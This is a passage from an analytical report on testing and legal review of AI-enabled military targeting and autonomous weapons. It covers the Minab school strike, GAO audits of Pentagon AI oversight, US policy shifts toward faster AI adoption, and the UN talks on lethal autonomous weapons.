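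Kane and Chaudhry (2026) are mostly concerned about speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but a hundred analysts working in parallel could have spent more than two hours on each, and analysts had studied some of the sites years earlier. Outsiders can't judge the quality of the review without knowing how many people did it and how many targets they rejected, and neither number is public.

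"Generate" and "prioritise" also describe different uses of a model. A model that finds new targets in satellite images can misidentify a building, while a model that ranks entries in an existing database may only pass on an error that a person made long before.

### The Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. AP (2026) reported that it killed more than 100 children and called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

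The evidence that the missile was American is strong. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, and identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. People briefed on the inquiry told Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated information. By early July, the US government had not formally accepted blame or released its findings.

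Accounts of how the error survived rest on unnamed sources. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was in a tool that was not connected to the target database. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date because they wanted targets quickly. Both accounts could be true, but others are harder to reconcile. One person told the Washington Post that the target list described the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby and did not know whether officials had confused the two (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

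The available evidence points to a failure of data and review in the strike on the Minab school in Iran, but it does not settle whether AI contributed. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans in interviews for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that it looked like an accurate strike on the wrong coordinates, though he had no inside knowledge. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats whether AI was used to identify the school as an open question. No published evidence shows that Claude or Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it or had any chance to flag it.

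An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this error, because the label was wrong and the test would have marked a model correct for calling the school a military building.

Testing the database would have been more likely to catch the error. Officers are supposed to check old target information against fresh satellite imagery, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. Checking a sample is not enough. If analysts had re-examined a random 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets and found no mistakes, the other 700 could still have included up to eight wrong entries, at 95% confidence. When a single wrong entry can lead to the deaths of a hundred children, someone has to check every target near civilians, or the software has to block any target whose information is too old. Testers can then try to get past the block, including by asking a hurried senior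 officer to override it.

Exercises can also test the reviewers. Suppose an exercise planted twenty former bases now used as schools or clinics among 1,000 proposed targets. If reviewers working at wartime speed caught only twelve of them, commanders would know before a war that the review was not a dependable safeguard.

### Why the record is so incomplete

Militaries keep much of the evidence secret, sometimes from their own staff. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot is classified. Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the Minab inquiry's interviews with those involved, according to Cohen's sources, although commanders still planning strikes could have used the interviews to avoid mistakes. A standard third stage of damage assessment had not begun by July, and one US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Developers may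 know no more than the public about how militaries use their software. Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA.

People also have reasons to publish good news and hold back bad. DARPA released the X-62A's safety record but not its score. After the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that they had done less damage than President Trump claimed, and the defence secretary was angry when the press reported it. The agency's director later lost his job, according to Cohen. An analyst aware of this may hesitate to report that a targeting system performs badly.

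Even full honesty about known accidents would not give an error rate, which requires counts of both uses and errors. The Patriot case is unusual because the number of sorties is public. For Iran, there is a count of strikes but not of mistaken ones. The Minab strike became known because many children died in a recognisable building in a town. An error on an empty road may never be reported, so the known errors are a minimum. For loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), even the number of autonomous attacks is uncertain. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) notes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether they have used such weapons without human oversight.

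Assigning an error to the model, the data or the people is difficult even with good access to the evidence. The Tornado inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witnesses from both countries, and it listed eight contributory factors without naming one as decisive. Several of them were probably necessary, so the Tornado would have survived if any one of those had been absent. A strike may likewise have both human and AI causes, so investigators may not be able to attribute it to only one of them.

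Investigators can replay a decision to check whether an error came from the model or its data. For a strike like the one at Minab, they would run the same version of the model on the same data, then correct the database entry and run it again. The model was passing on a bad entry if the school drops off the list, but has a fault of its own if the school stays. Investigators could also give the original list to fresh reviewers, with the age of each entry marked, and count how many reject the school. These tests depend on the system recording, at the time of the decision, the model version, the inputs, the ranking, any warnings and who overrode them.

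## Audits of how far the guidance is followed

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, issued three reports between December 2025 and October 2026 on weapons testing, AI purchases and the Department of Defense's oversight of AI. None was designed to check whether weapons programmes comply with Directive 3000.09 or the manual on testing AI. The reports are therefore better evidence of how well equipped the department is to apply its rules than of how often it breaks them.

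### Oversight of responsible AI

The Department of Defense calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI." In 2022 it drew up 64 lines of work to apply its ethical principles at each stage of a system's life. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the armed services, agencies and commands apply it to their own systems, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

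By February 2026 these organisations had reported 378 uses of AI. Officials were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO surveyed ten of the organisations about one use each between June and August 2025. One of these uses was automatic target recognition, the hypothetical drone's task.

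Nine organisations had set up or begun to set up an oversight body in their guidance, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.

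The most worrying result for weapons is that three did not know about monitoring. If nobody watches a drone's outputs in service, nobody will notice when its network starts to confuse buses with tanks. The four without matching requirements are harder to interpret, because a requirement for 95% recall makes a drone more reliable even if no official has linked it to a tenet.

GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Even if it had drawn the ten at random, four in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The organisations were also describing their own systems.

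*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office running the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The services themselves do most of the checking of the 378 systems, so the shortage mainly delays the tools and guidance that the services share. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were still unfinished.

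A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials were busy with other projects, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four organisations said that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit on an anonymous website, adds two complaints that matter for weapons. The Marine Corps told GAO that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. A team that trains a targeting network on secret images cannot check it with tools that run only on unclassified computers. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics.

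GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email, and GAO set no completion date. The department has been slow to act on an earlier recommendation to set a timetable for defining and identifying its AI workforce. In August 2024 it promised to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026, but by September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information.

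### Testers who arrive late

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the department's testing policies with four practices GAO had seen at leading companies, and examined eight current programmes, including the F-35 fighter and an amphibious landing craft. It left out classified programmes, which may well include many autonomous weapons. It also left out advisory guidance because programmes are free to ignore it, so the department got no credit for the guidebooks' advice to involve testers early.

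In the table, a digital twin is a virtual copy of a product that changes as new data arrive from the real one, and a digital thread is a shared source of current data for everyone working on the product.

| Practice | What it means for testing | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Involve testers early | Testers help to write the plan for acquiring the weapon | Nearly half the programmes had not asked testers for input on that plan |
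| Test in repeated cycles | Test plans combine developmental and operational testing and repeat it as the design changes | Apart from cybersecurity tests, department-wide policy requires this only of software programmes |
| Use digital twins and threads | Testers can use the contractor's virtual model and data | None of the programmes planned to use them for testing in cycles |
| Seek user feedback throughout | A written agreement sets out how users will contribute during testing | Department-wide testing policy calls for user feedback only in urgent programmes |

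The policies for software and urgent purchases came closest to the four practices. The policies for the other two routes, which account for most weapons spending, largely lacked them. A small attack drone might be bought through one of the faster routes and so be covered by the better policies.

GAO also found that the department had not adopted in policy or practice the "test and evaluation as a continuum" approach that its guidebooks recommend. Officials had drafted a new developmental testing policy that would move the department towards it.

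Testers who are brought in late can lack the information they need. Air Force testers depend on acquisition officials to obtain a contractor's models and data, and Air Force officials said that this had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said that the system gives programme managers little reason to contact them early, and that many managers put off testing while they deal with other problems.

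GAO's four practices come from companies that release a "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough functions to be useful, and improve it as customers respond. An army cannot rely on wrongful engagements to show it what to improve, but it could still use the method by first issuing a drone as an unarmed scout. Soldiers would have something useful while testers collected data on false positives.

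GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly for changes to policy. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which asked the Navy to require written agreements on user feedback. The Navy answered that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators. GAO does not consider this equivalent, because a written agreement would set out how operators contribute throughout testing. The department and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO then clarified that delays have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late.

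### Buying AI without agreed tests

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases by four federal agencies, including four purchases by the Department of Defense. Officials at these agencies and at the Department of Commerce all had difficulty deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract. Officials at NIST, which is part of Commerce, said that well-defined universal tests do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex.

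Project Maven, the target-finding programme later used in the Iran campaign, is the most relevant case. The Department of Defense first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers to account for what they delivered. Officials have since been adding measures of model performance to follow-on contracts, and they give several suppliers small contracts to test their products before making a larger commitment.

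The Federal Emergency Management Agency faced a similar trade-off when it bought software to help draft disaster plans. It used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, but under the existing terms it could not require the supplier to test the software after the award. A weapons programme that buys a drone quickly on standard terms could lose the right to retest it after each software update.

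FEMA also bought a model that assesses storm damage from aerial pictures. Its officials noticed that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They passed their comments to the supplier but kept no record that other officials could use. GAO found that none of the four agencies required staff to collect such lessons, and all four agreed to change their policies. In a weapons programme, a team without such a record could send a drone trained on forest images to the desert.

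### Process and performance

A programme could follow every practice that GAO looks for and still produce a bad weapon. Its testers might join on the first day, work from an excellent digital twin and meet users every month, yet the drone's network might still label one tractor in fifty as a tank. Conversely, a team with poor paperwork might have an accurate network.

Auditors learn more from a missing step than from a completed one. If testers never received the training data, they cannot rule out that the network was trained on some of the test pictures, so a high score is weak evidence of reliability. An audit of process can therefore show that a claim of reliability lacks support, but not that the weapon is reliable.

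GAO also did not show that its four practices produce more reliable weapons. Auditors would have to compare test or combat results from many programmes that followed the practices with results from similar programmes that did not, and GAO had only eight programmes, chosen as illustrations.

Auditors with the right clearances could measure performance more directly. They could run the version of the network that soldiers are using on the testing agency's independent test set and compare the result with the score that officials saw when they approved the weapon. A large difference would mean that the software had changed or that the original report was wrong.

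Audits are difficult partly because the principles to be checked are so broad. *Safe and Effective*, a CNAS study of defence testing published in March 2025, recommends turning principles such as "equitability" into measurable performance figures. For the drone, officials might replace a general promise of reliability with a maximum rate of wrongful engagements in each kind of weather. An auditor could then check whether the drone stayed within those limits.

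CNAS also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook "hidden AI". Otherwise, the drone's testers might concentrate on its vehicle recogniser without knowing that a learned model also determines when the tracker has lost its target. CNAS further recommends placing operators with developers early and giving testers and contractors shared, validated simulators. Sharing simulators would save money, but an error in one could distort test results in every programme that uses it.

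To speed up testing, CNAS recommends broadening the safety rules for test ranges to suit uncrewed systems. The rules developed around aircraft and vehicles with people inside, and failures of uncrewed systems put fewer lives at risk. Broader rules would let testers try more dangerous manoeuvres sooner. Uncrewed systems can still endanger people, however, and one malfunctioning robot boat threw a Navy captain into the sea.

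### Cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff, according to GAO. The order reduced the office from 94 people to 46.

The services' own agencies carry out operational tests, so the cuts did not directly remove the people who fly the drones. The director's office approves test plans for major programmes, judges whether tests were adequate and writes policy, including the manual on testing AI. A service that wants a weapon has a reason to interpret weak results generously, and fewer outsiders now check its judgement. The office also has fewer people to write the procedures for reinforcement learning and generative AI that the manual still lacks. If the office's work did duplicate the services' work,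 though, a smaller office could save time and do little harm.

A second order, in November 2025, required the department to modernise its test ranges and equipment, reduce oversight of testing and streamline test requirements. GAO had already sent its draft to the department for comment, so its findings do not cover the order's effects.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The main one, an AI strategy, created a Barrier Removal Board. The board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In a speech days later, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that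 the department now treats as "operational risks", as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports.

The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so some testing remains mandatory. By law, the director of operational testing must approve operational test plans for major programmes, and those programmes must complete initial operational testing before they go beyond low-rate production. A cheap drone may not cost enough to count as a major programme. Directive 3000.09 and the manual on testing AI are the department's own rules, so the board could presumably waive any part of them that isn't also required by law, including the requirement for an independent test set.

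The team that removes barriers is in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. The same under secretary sets policy for developmental testing, approves autonomous weapons before development and, since August 2025, has overseen the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. One official can therefore quickly settle a conflict between speed and testing, but is responsible for both.

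In the same strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the department then called itself, aimed to deploy the newest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. This aim mainly concerns large general-purpose models, not the small vision network on a drone. Thirty days is enough for some kinds of test. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need almost 1,000 independent trials a day without a failure. A computer can run that many using written questions or recorded scenes. At 20 live trials a day, testers would complete 600, enough to support a rate below about 1 in 200 if none failed. Installation and security checks also have to fit into the 30 days.

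Hegseth's strategy also changed the meaning of Responsible AI. GAO reports that the term now includes using models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. Removing a supplier's restriction makes a model available for more tasks, and testers then have to establish how well it does each one.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, replaced a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay", and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush leaves Americans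 exposed.

The memorandum still requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect its headings of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). That could fix the problem Maven's officials had with their early contracts, provided the new terms include measurable performance. The memorandum also orders an update to Directive 3000.09, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

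Reliability was also an issue in the dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the fight as one over who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. A court can settle those questions without learning how often Claude would choose the wrong target.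 Testers could measure that error rate for a particular weapon and mission, and a supplier's opinion, favourable or not, cannot replace their results. The government's worry about control also concerns reliability, because a weapon that depends on a model would fail if the supplier switched the model off.

### Speed against assurance

People who want faster fielding argue that delay also gets people killed, because soldiers keep using worse weapons or do dangerous jobs themselves until a better drone is approved. GAO found that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years for a similar group in 2019. An enemy can change its camouflage overnight, so a long test may give precise results about conditions that no longer exist. Early use also produces data that no test range can supply. They can point to Maven, which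 began with poor requirements and became a central part of American targeting.

Their opponents reply that a weapon that reaches soldiers early can still be useless to them. They argue that testing usually reveals existing faults that soldiers or civilians would otherwise discover. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" and traces many delays to unrealistic plans that testing merely exposed. CNAS notes that design changes cost more the later they come. Soldiers may also refuse to use a system they do not trust. The Department of Defense made this argument in 2022, when it presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by overcoming hesitancy. On this view, Maven is a warning because its officials gave up leverage over suppliers to save time and had to regain it later.

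A calculation shows what the two sides would need to know. Suppose a new drone would save five soldiers' lives a month, but there is a 20% chance that it has a fault that would kill 100 civilians before anyone corrected it. A six-month trial that was certain to find the fault would prevent 20 civilian deaths on average, but 30 soldiers would die because of the delay. A one-month trial with a 75% chance of finding the fault would prevent 15 civilian deaths on average, and five soldiers would die because of the delay.

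With these numbers, the short trial is better than either the long trial or no trial. The calculation counts every death equally and leaves out the legal duties to civilians, which an army cannot set aside to move faster. It also depends on figures nobody has before testing. The 20% is a guess about the drone's faults, and the five lives a month is a claim about its performance, perhaps from the company selling it. Without a trial, officials do not know how many lives a delay would lose.

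Many of the practical proposals would help both sides. Early access to a contractor's data, automated tests on recorded scenes and unarmed first versions all save time and improve the evidence. The two sides still disagree about what to do when the results are late or poor. Supporters of speed would use the urgent-need waivers in Directive 3000.09 more freely and correct faults in the field. This approach is easier to defend for a drone that only reports vehicles to an operator than for one that attacks them, because the operator can still reject a wrong report.

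## What the law of war requires a test to show

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids some attacks however much they would help the attacker, so a weapon that would save soldiers' lives can still be unlawful to use. According to the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), the law obliges states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". A test can therefore only give the people who develop, approve and launch a drone the facts they need to obey the law, and cannot show that the drone itself obeys it.

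### Four duties and whom they bind

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

| Duty | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives; civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting | Every party to an armed conflict, including armed groups |
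| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Every party to an armed conflict |
| Precautions in attack | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Every party to an armed conflict, though states dispute some details |
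| Weapons review (Article 36) | Determine during development or purchase whether the law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances | States that have ratified the protocol |

More than 170 states have ratified the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India and Turkey have not. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind them as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states rather than from treaties.

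Governments disagree about whether customary international law also requires a weapons review. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the expert group in September 2026 that each state should review weapons according to its own obligations, and that accepting the group's text did not mean accepting it as customary law. The United States reviews new weapons under its own rules, including Directive 3000.09. Article 36 prescribes no tests, and a state need not publish its findings.

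It is also unclear what a state must review. EJIL: Talk! points out that the description of autonomous weapons agreed in September covers anything that can contribute to an attack, so sensors and software that are not weapons might need review because they could feed information to a weapon.

### A correct label and an unlawful attack

The law of war forbids attacking a soldier who clearly shows an intention to surrender, provided the soldier stops fighting and does not try to escape. The soldier's uniform and face stay the same, so a network that labels the person "enemy soldier" is as accurate after the surrender as before it, even though an attack is now a crime. Raised arms may mean surrender or a signal to someone else. The law also protects unconscious soldiers, who cannot raise their arms. Held-out pictures with one label each do not test whether a weapon detects that a soldier has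 become protected from attack.

Whether a civilian is a lawful target also depends on what the person is doing. From 150 metres up, a shovel on a farmer's shoulder can look like a rifle, and testers can film people carrying shovels to measure how often a network confuses the two. But the same farmer becomes a lawful target while using the shovel to bury a mine for one side. The label "shovel" is correct in both cases, so testing its accuracy doesn't show whether the network can tell them apart.

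A drone that recognizes weapons perfectly could still attack civilians. Suppose 20 adults in a village carry rifles, and five are fighters while 15 are herders guarding their animals. A drone that attacks everyone with a rifle would score 100% on a test of rifle recognition, but three quarters of the people it attacked would be civilians. To test whether a drone can identify lawful targets, someone has to decide who in the test data was taking a direct part in the fighting, and military lawyers do not always agree on that.

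The hypothetical drone's label, "armoured vehicle", is closer to a legal category. A tank is a military objective by its nature, while a bus becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, for instance when it carries troops to the front. The ICRC (2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ban would spare testers the almost hopeless task of measuring whether a machine can tell a fighter from a herder. Some hard cases would remain, such as an armoured ambulance or a tank crew climbing out to surrender.

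Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about the person's status. A drone that fires whenever its model's score exceeds 0.9 applies a numerical threshold for doubt, but the law doesn't set one. The law also doesn't set an error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate (unable to be directed at a specific military objective).

Judges have had trouble setting numerical standards. In 2011 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, used a distance of 200 metres from a military target to help decide whether shelling had been unlawful. The appeal judges rejected that standard the following year because the trial judges had not explained where it came from. A government that sets a limit on wrongful engagements should expect to be asked how it chose that limit.

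### Weighing civilian harm

Suppose a drone correctly identifies a tank parked beside a bus with 12 passengers. Whether it may attack depends on the military advantage of destroying the tank at that moment. Destroying a tank that is about to break through a line held by 40 soldiers gives a far greater advantage than destroying one waiting for repairs, and the two can look the same from above. States have never agreed on a unit for comparing military advantage with civilian harm, or on what ratio of harm to advantage is excessive.

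Armies do use thresholds for expected civilian deaths in their own procedures. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The threshold determined who had to approve a strike but not whether the strike was lawful.

Testers can measure much of what goes into the commander's judgement, including how far fragments fly and how often the drone overlooks people near its target. They cannot score the judgement itself as right or wrong, because experienced commanders with the same facts may reasonably disagree. With an autonomous drone, the commander also has to judge every attack the drone might make in its area before launching it, so a test result that covers only the most likely attack is not enough.

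Test results also affect what a commander can claim not to have known. The law allows for mistakes that were reasonable given the information available at the time. Suppose a commander has a report showing 33% precision over the supply road and still sends ten drones there, each to attack one vehicle. The commander should expect six or seven of them to hit the wrong vehicle, and could hardly call those strikes unforeseeable accidents. The duty of precaution would require the commander to use a less harmful weapon or attack in a different place, if either were feasible. A commander who never asked for the report would also have a poor defence, since reading it is an easy way to check what the weapon is likely to hit.

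### When a reviewed weapon changes

A weapons review covers how a state expects to use a weapon. Mexico told the expert group in September that reviews should identify in advance the conditions necessary for lawful use, according to another United Nations transcript. If the drone was tested only in a forest in summer, its reviewers have grounds to approve it only for similar conditions.

After retraining, that approval may no longer hold. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS calls for a new review when a change has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked them to delete "significant" because governments could interpret it too loosely. But without the word, a team that retrains its network every week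 would need a full legal review every week, and might make the reviews superficial as a result.

An overall measure of change would be a poor guide to whether the change is significant. Suppose testers run the old and new networks on recordings of 10,000 vehicles, and the networks disagree on 20 of them, or 0.2%. If the recordings include 30 ambulances and the new network newly classifies 15 of them as targets, the drone would now attack half the ambulances it meets. A better rule is to repeat the review whenever a change could alter the reviewers' conclusion. Such changes would include a new kind of target, a new sensor, a larger area of use, or more errors on people and objects that the law protects.

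If an enemy covers its missile batteries with vegetation overnight, an air force that retrains its network to recognise them cannot send each update to lawyers in the capital. Article 36 requires the state to review new weapons but does not specify which officials must do so, and a government could therefore argue that staff in the field may review updates themselves. That argument works only if the original review has already set limits on what they may approve. The original review could specify the kinds of target, the area and the sensors, along with a test on recorded scenes that every update must pass. Field staff could then approve a network retrained to recognise the same batteries under vegetation, but not one that also attacks the lorries supplying them, because nobody has reviewed lorries as a target.

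The US Food and Drug Administration already uses a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. Under guidance it completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can have a plan for future changes approved together with the device, and needs no new application for changes that follow the plan.

Field reviews would still be risky. The officers who approve an update need the weapon by morning, and they may have few pictures of the ambulances or buses that the update could endanger. Small changes can also add up. If each night's network differs from the previous one on 0.2% of decisions, then after thirty nights the network could differ from the one the lawyers reviewed on up to 6% of decisions. Testers therefore have to compare every update with the reviewed version as well as the previous night's.

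A weapon that keeps learning during a mission leaves no time for review. Under the December draft, states "should" ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This would stop a drone from extending its own search area, but it might not stop the network from gradually changing what it recognises as a tank, because the parameter "attack tanks" would stay the same. The draft separately bans the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. That ban is a better safeguard, because a commander could not rely on earlier test results to anticipate what a changed network will do.

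### The case that no test is enough

Many opponents of autonomous weapons accept that testing is useful but deny that it could ever make some of these weapons acceptable. One of their arguments is that the law bans effects nobody can anticipate, so using a weapon whose behavior nobody can anticipate is unlawful whatever its test score. According to Stop Killer Robots, realistic simulations indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and more complex ones could not be reliably tested this way. Conn et al. (2025) add that when a weapon has more parts, an error in one can affect the others in more complex ways.

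The statistics of rare failures partly support the argument, because trials cover few of the situations a weapon could encounter and an enemy will look for the others. But the law does not require certainty about each shot. Gunners may fire without knowing where a particular shell will land, if they know how widely the shells scatter. The argument is strongest against a weapon that searches a large area for a long time, because nobody can put similar limits on what it may encounter.

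An objection based on human dignity would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person killed because a model's score exceeded 0.9 has been treated as an object, since nobody considered whether that particular person should die. The December draft repeats the rule that people remain under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", and this rule may give the objection a basis in law.

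Critics answer that a bomber crew knows nothing about the people below either, and that potential victims might prefer the weapon that kills fewer of them. But a crew at least acts on someone's decision to attack that place at that time. No experiment can settle this disagreement, and it has little bearing on weapons that attack only unoccupied equipment. That may be why the ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and restrictions on all others.

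Opponents also warn that nobody may be responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (not the Sparrow of the Pentagon study) argued in 2007 that it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for actions they could not predict or control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so prosecutors may be unable to charge anyone.

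Good test records narrow this gap. If a commander authorized to use the drone only in forests sends it into a town, the records help to show who was at fault. But a drone with an approved error rate of 1 in 10,000 will sometimes err even when everyone has followed the rules, and then the records do not help because no individual has done anything wrong. The state may still owe compensation, though the victims' families may want more than that. Accidents with ordinary weapons can also leave no one at fault, but an army that launches thousands of drones would produce such cases regularly.

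### The case for limits and comparison

The best reply to the argument about unpredictability is that commanders can restrict a weapon until its effects become predictable enough. The December draft lists suitable restrictions: the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They can reduce harm more than a better network would. The hypothetical network wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles in its held-out test. If 5,000 civilian vehicles use a road in a day, it would flag about 100 of them. If the commander instead limits the drone to 15 minutes over a closed sector where scouts expect two civilian vehicles, the average falls to 0.04, with no change to the network:

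expected wrong flags = civilian vehicles in the area × share wrongly flagged

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the scouts' estimate. If 50 cars of fleeing families enter the sector, the expected number rises to one. With restrictions, showing compliance depends less on the network and more on people's predictions of who will be there, so testers need to check those predictions as well.

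Supporters also compare autonomous weapons with soldiers, arguing that tired and frightened soldiers make mistakes and that the law has never required perfection from them. Russia told a preparatory meeting that these weapons offer big advantages and could significantly reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from September 2026. That may be true of some weapons in some conditions, but it is a claim about error rates, and no government has published a comparison of autonomous weapons and human crews facing the same targets.

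The duty of precaution concerns the feasible alternatives, and soldiers acting alone are only one of them, so a test showing that an autonomous drone makes fewer errors than human crews would not settle the legal question either. If crews wrongly attack ten vehicles in a trial, the autonomous drone wrongly attacks six, and the same drone wrongly attacks two when an operator must approve its attacks, the autonomous version is better than the crews but still hard to justify wherever the radio link to the operator works.

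Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that existing law already forbids the ones that worry opponents most. If a state cannot tell what its weapon will attack, it cannot complete an honest review under Article 36, and its commanders cannot take proper precautions. They must therefore test the weapon before using it, and must not use it if the tests are inconclusive. This is a good answer to the objection that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, but not to the objection that they violate human dignity. It also relies on governments to hold back a weapon they want when the results are inconclusive, even though they conduct the reviews themselves, often in secret.

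### Testing in the UN talks

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) reports that the expert group had agreed by 2023 that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. The December 2025 draft is more specific, saying that before using these weapons, states "should" make sure people understand the weapons' capabilities, limitations and likely effects through testing and evaluation that includes realistic simulations. States should also train operators and take measures against biased data and automation bias. The draft does not specify how many trials are enough or what result counts as a pass.

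The text changed in several ways before the experts adopted it on 4 September 2026. On the last day, Turkey listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those containing "must", which is stronger than the "should" in the December version. Turkey also recorded its view that the text creates no new obligations and does not require anyone to share source code or training data. On that reading, one government could not use the text to demand the evidence behind another's test results.

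The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, records comments on other changes in the previous day's draft. Peru welcomed requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability, but Chile regretted that explainability was not among them. A neural network's individual decisions are hard to explain, so omitting explainability makes the text easier for such a system to satisfy.

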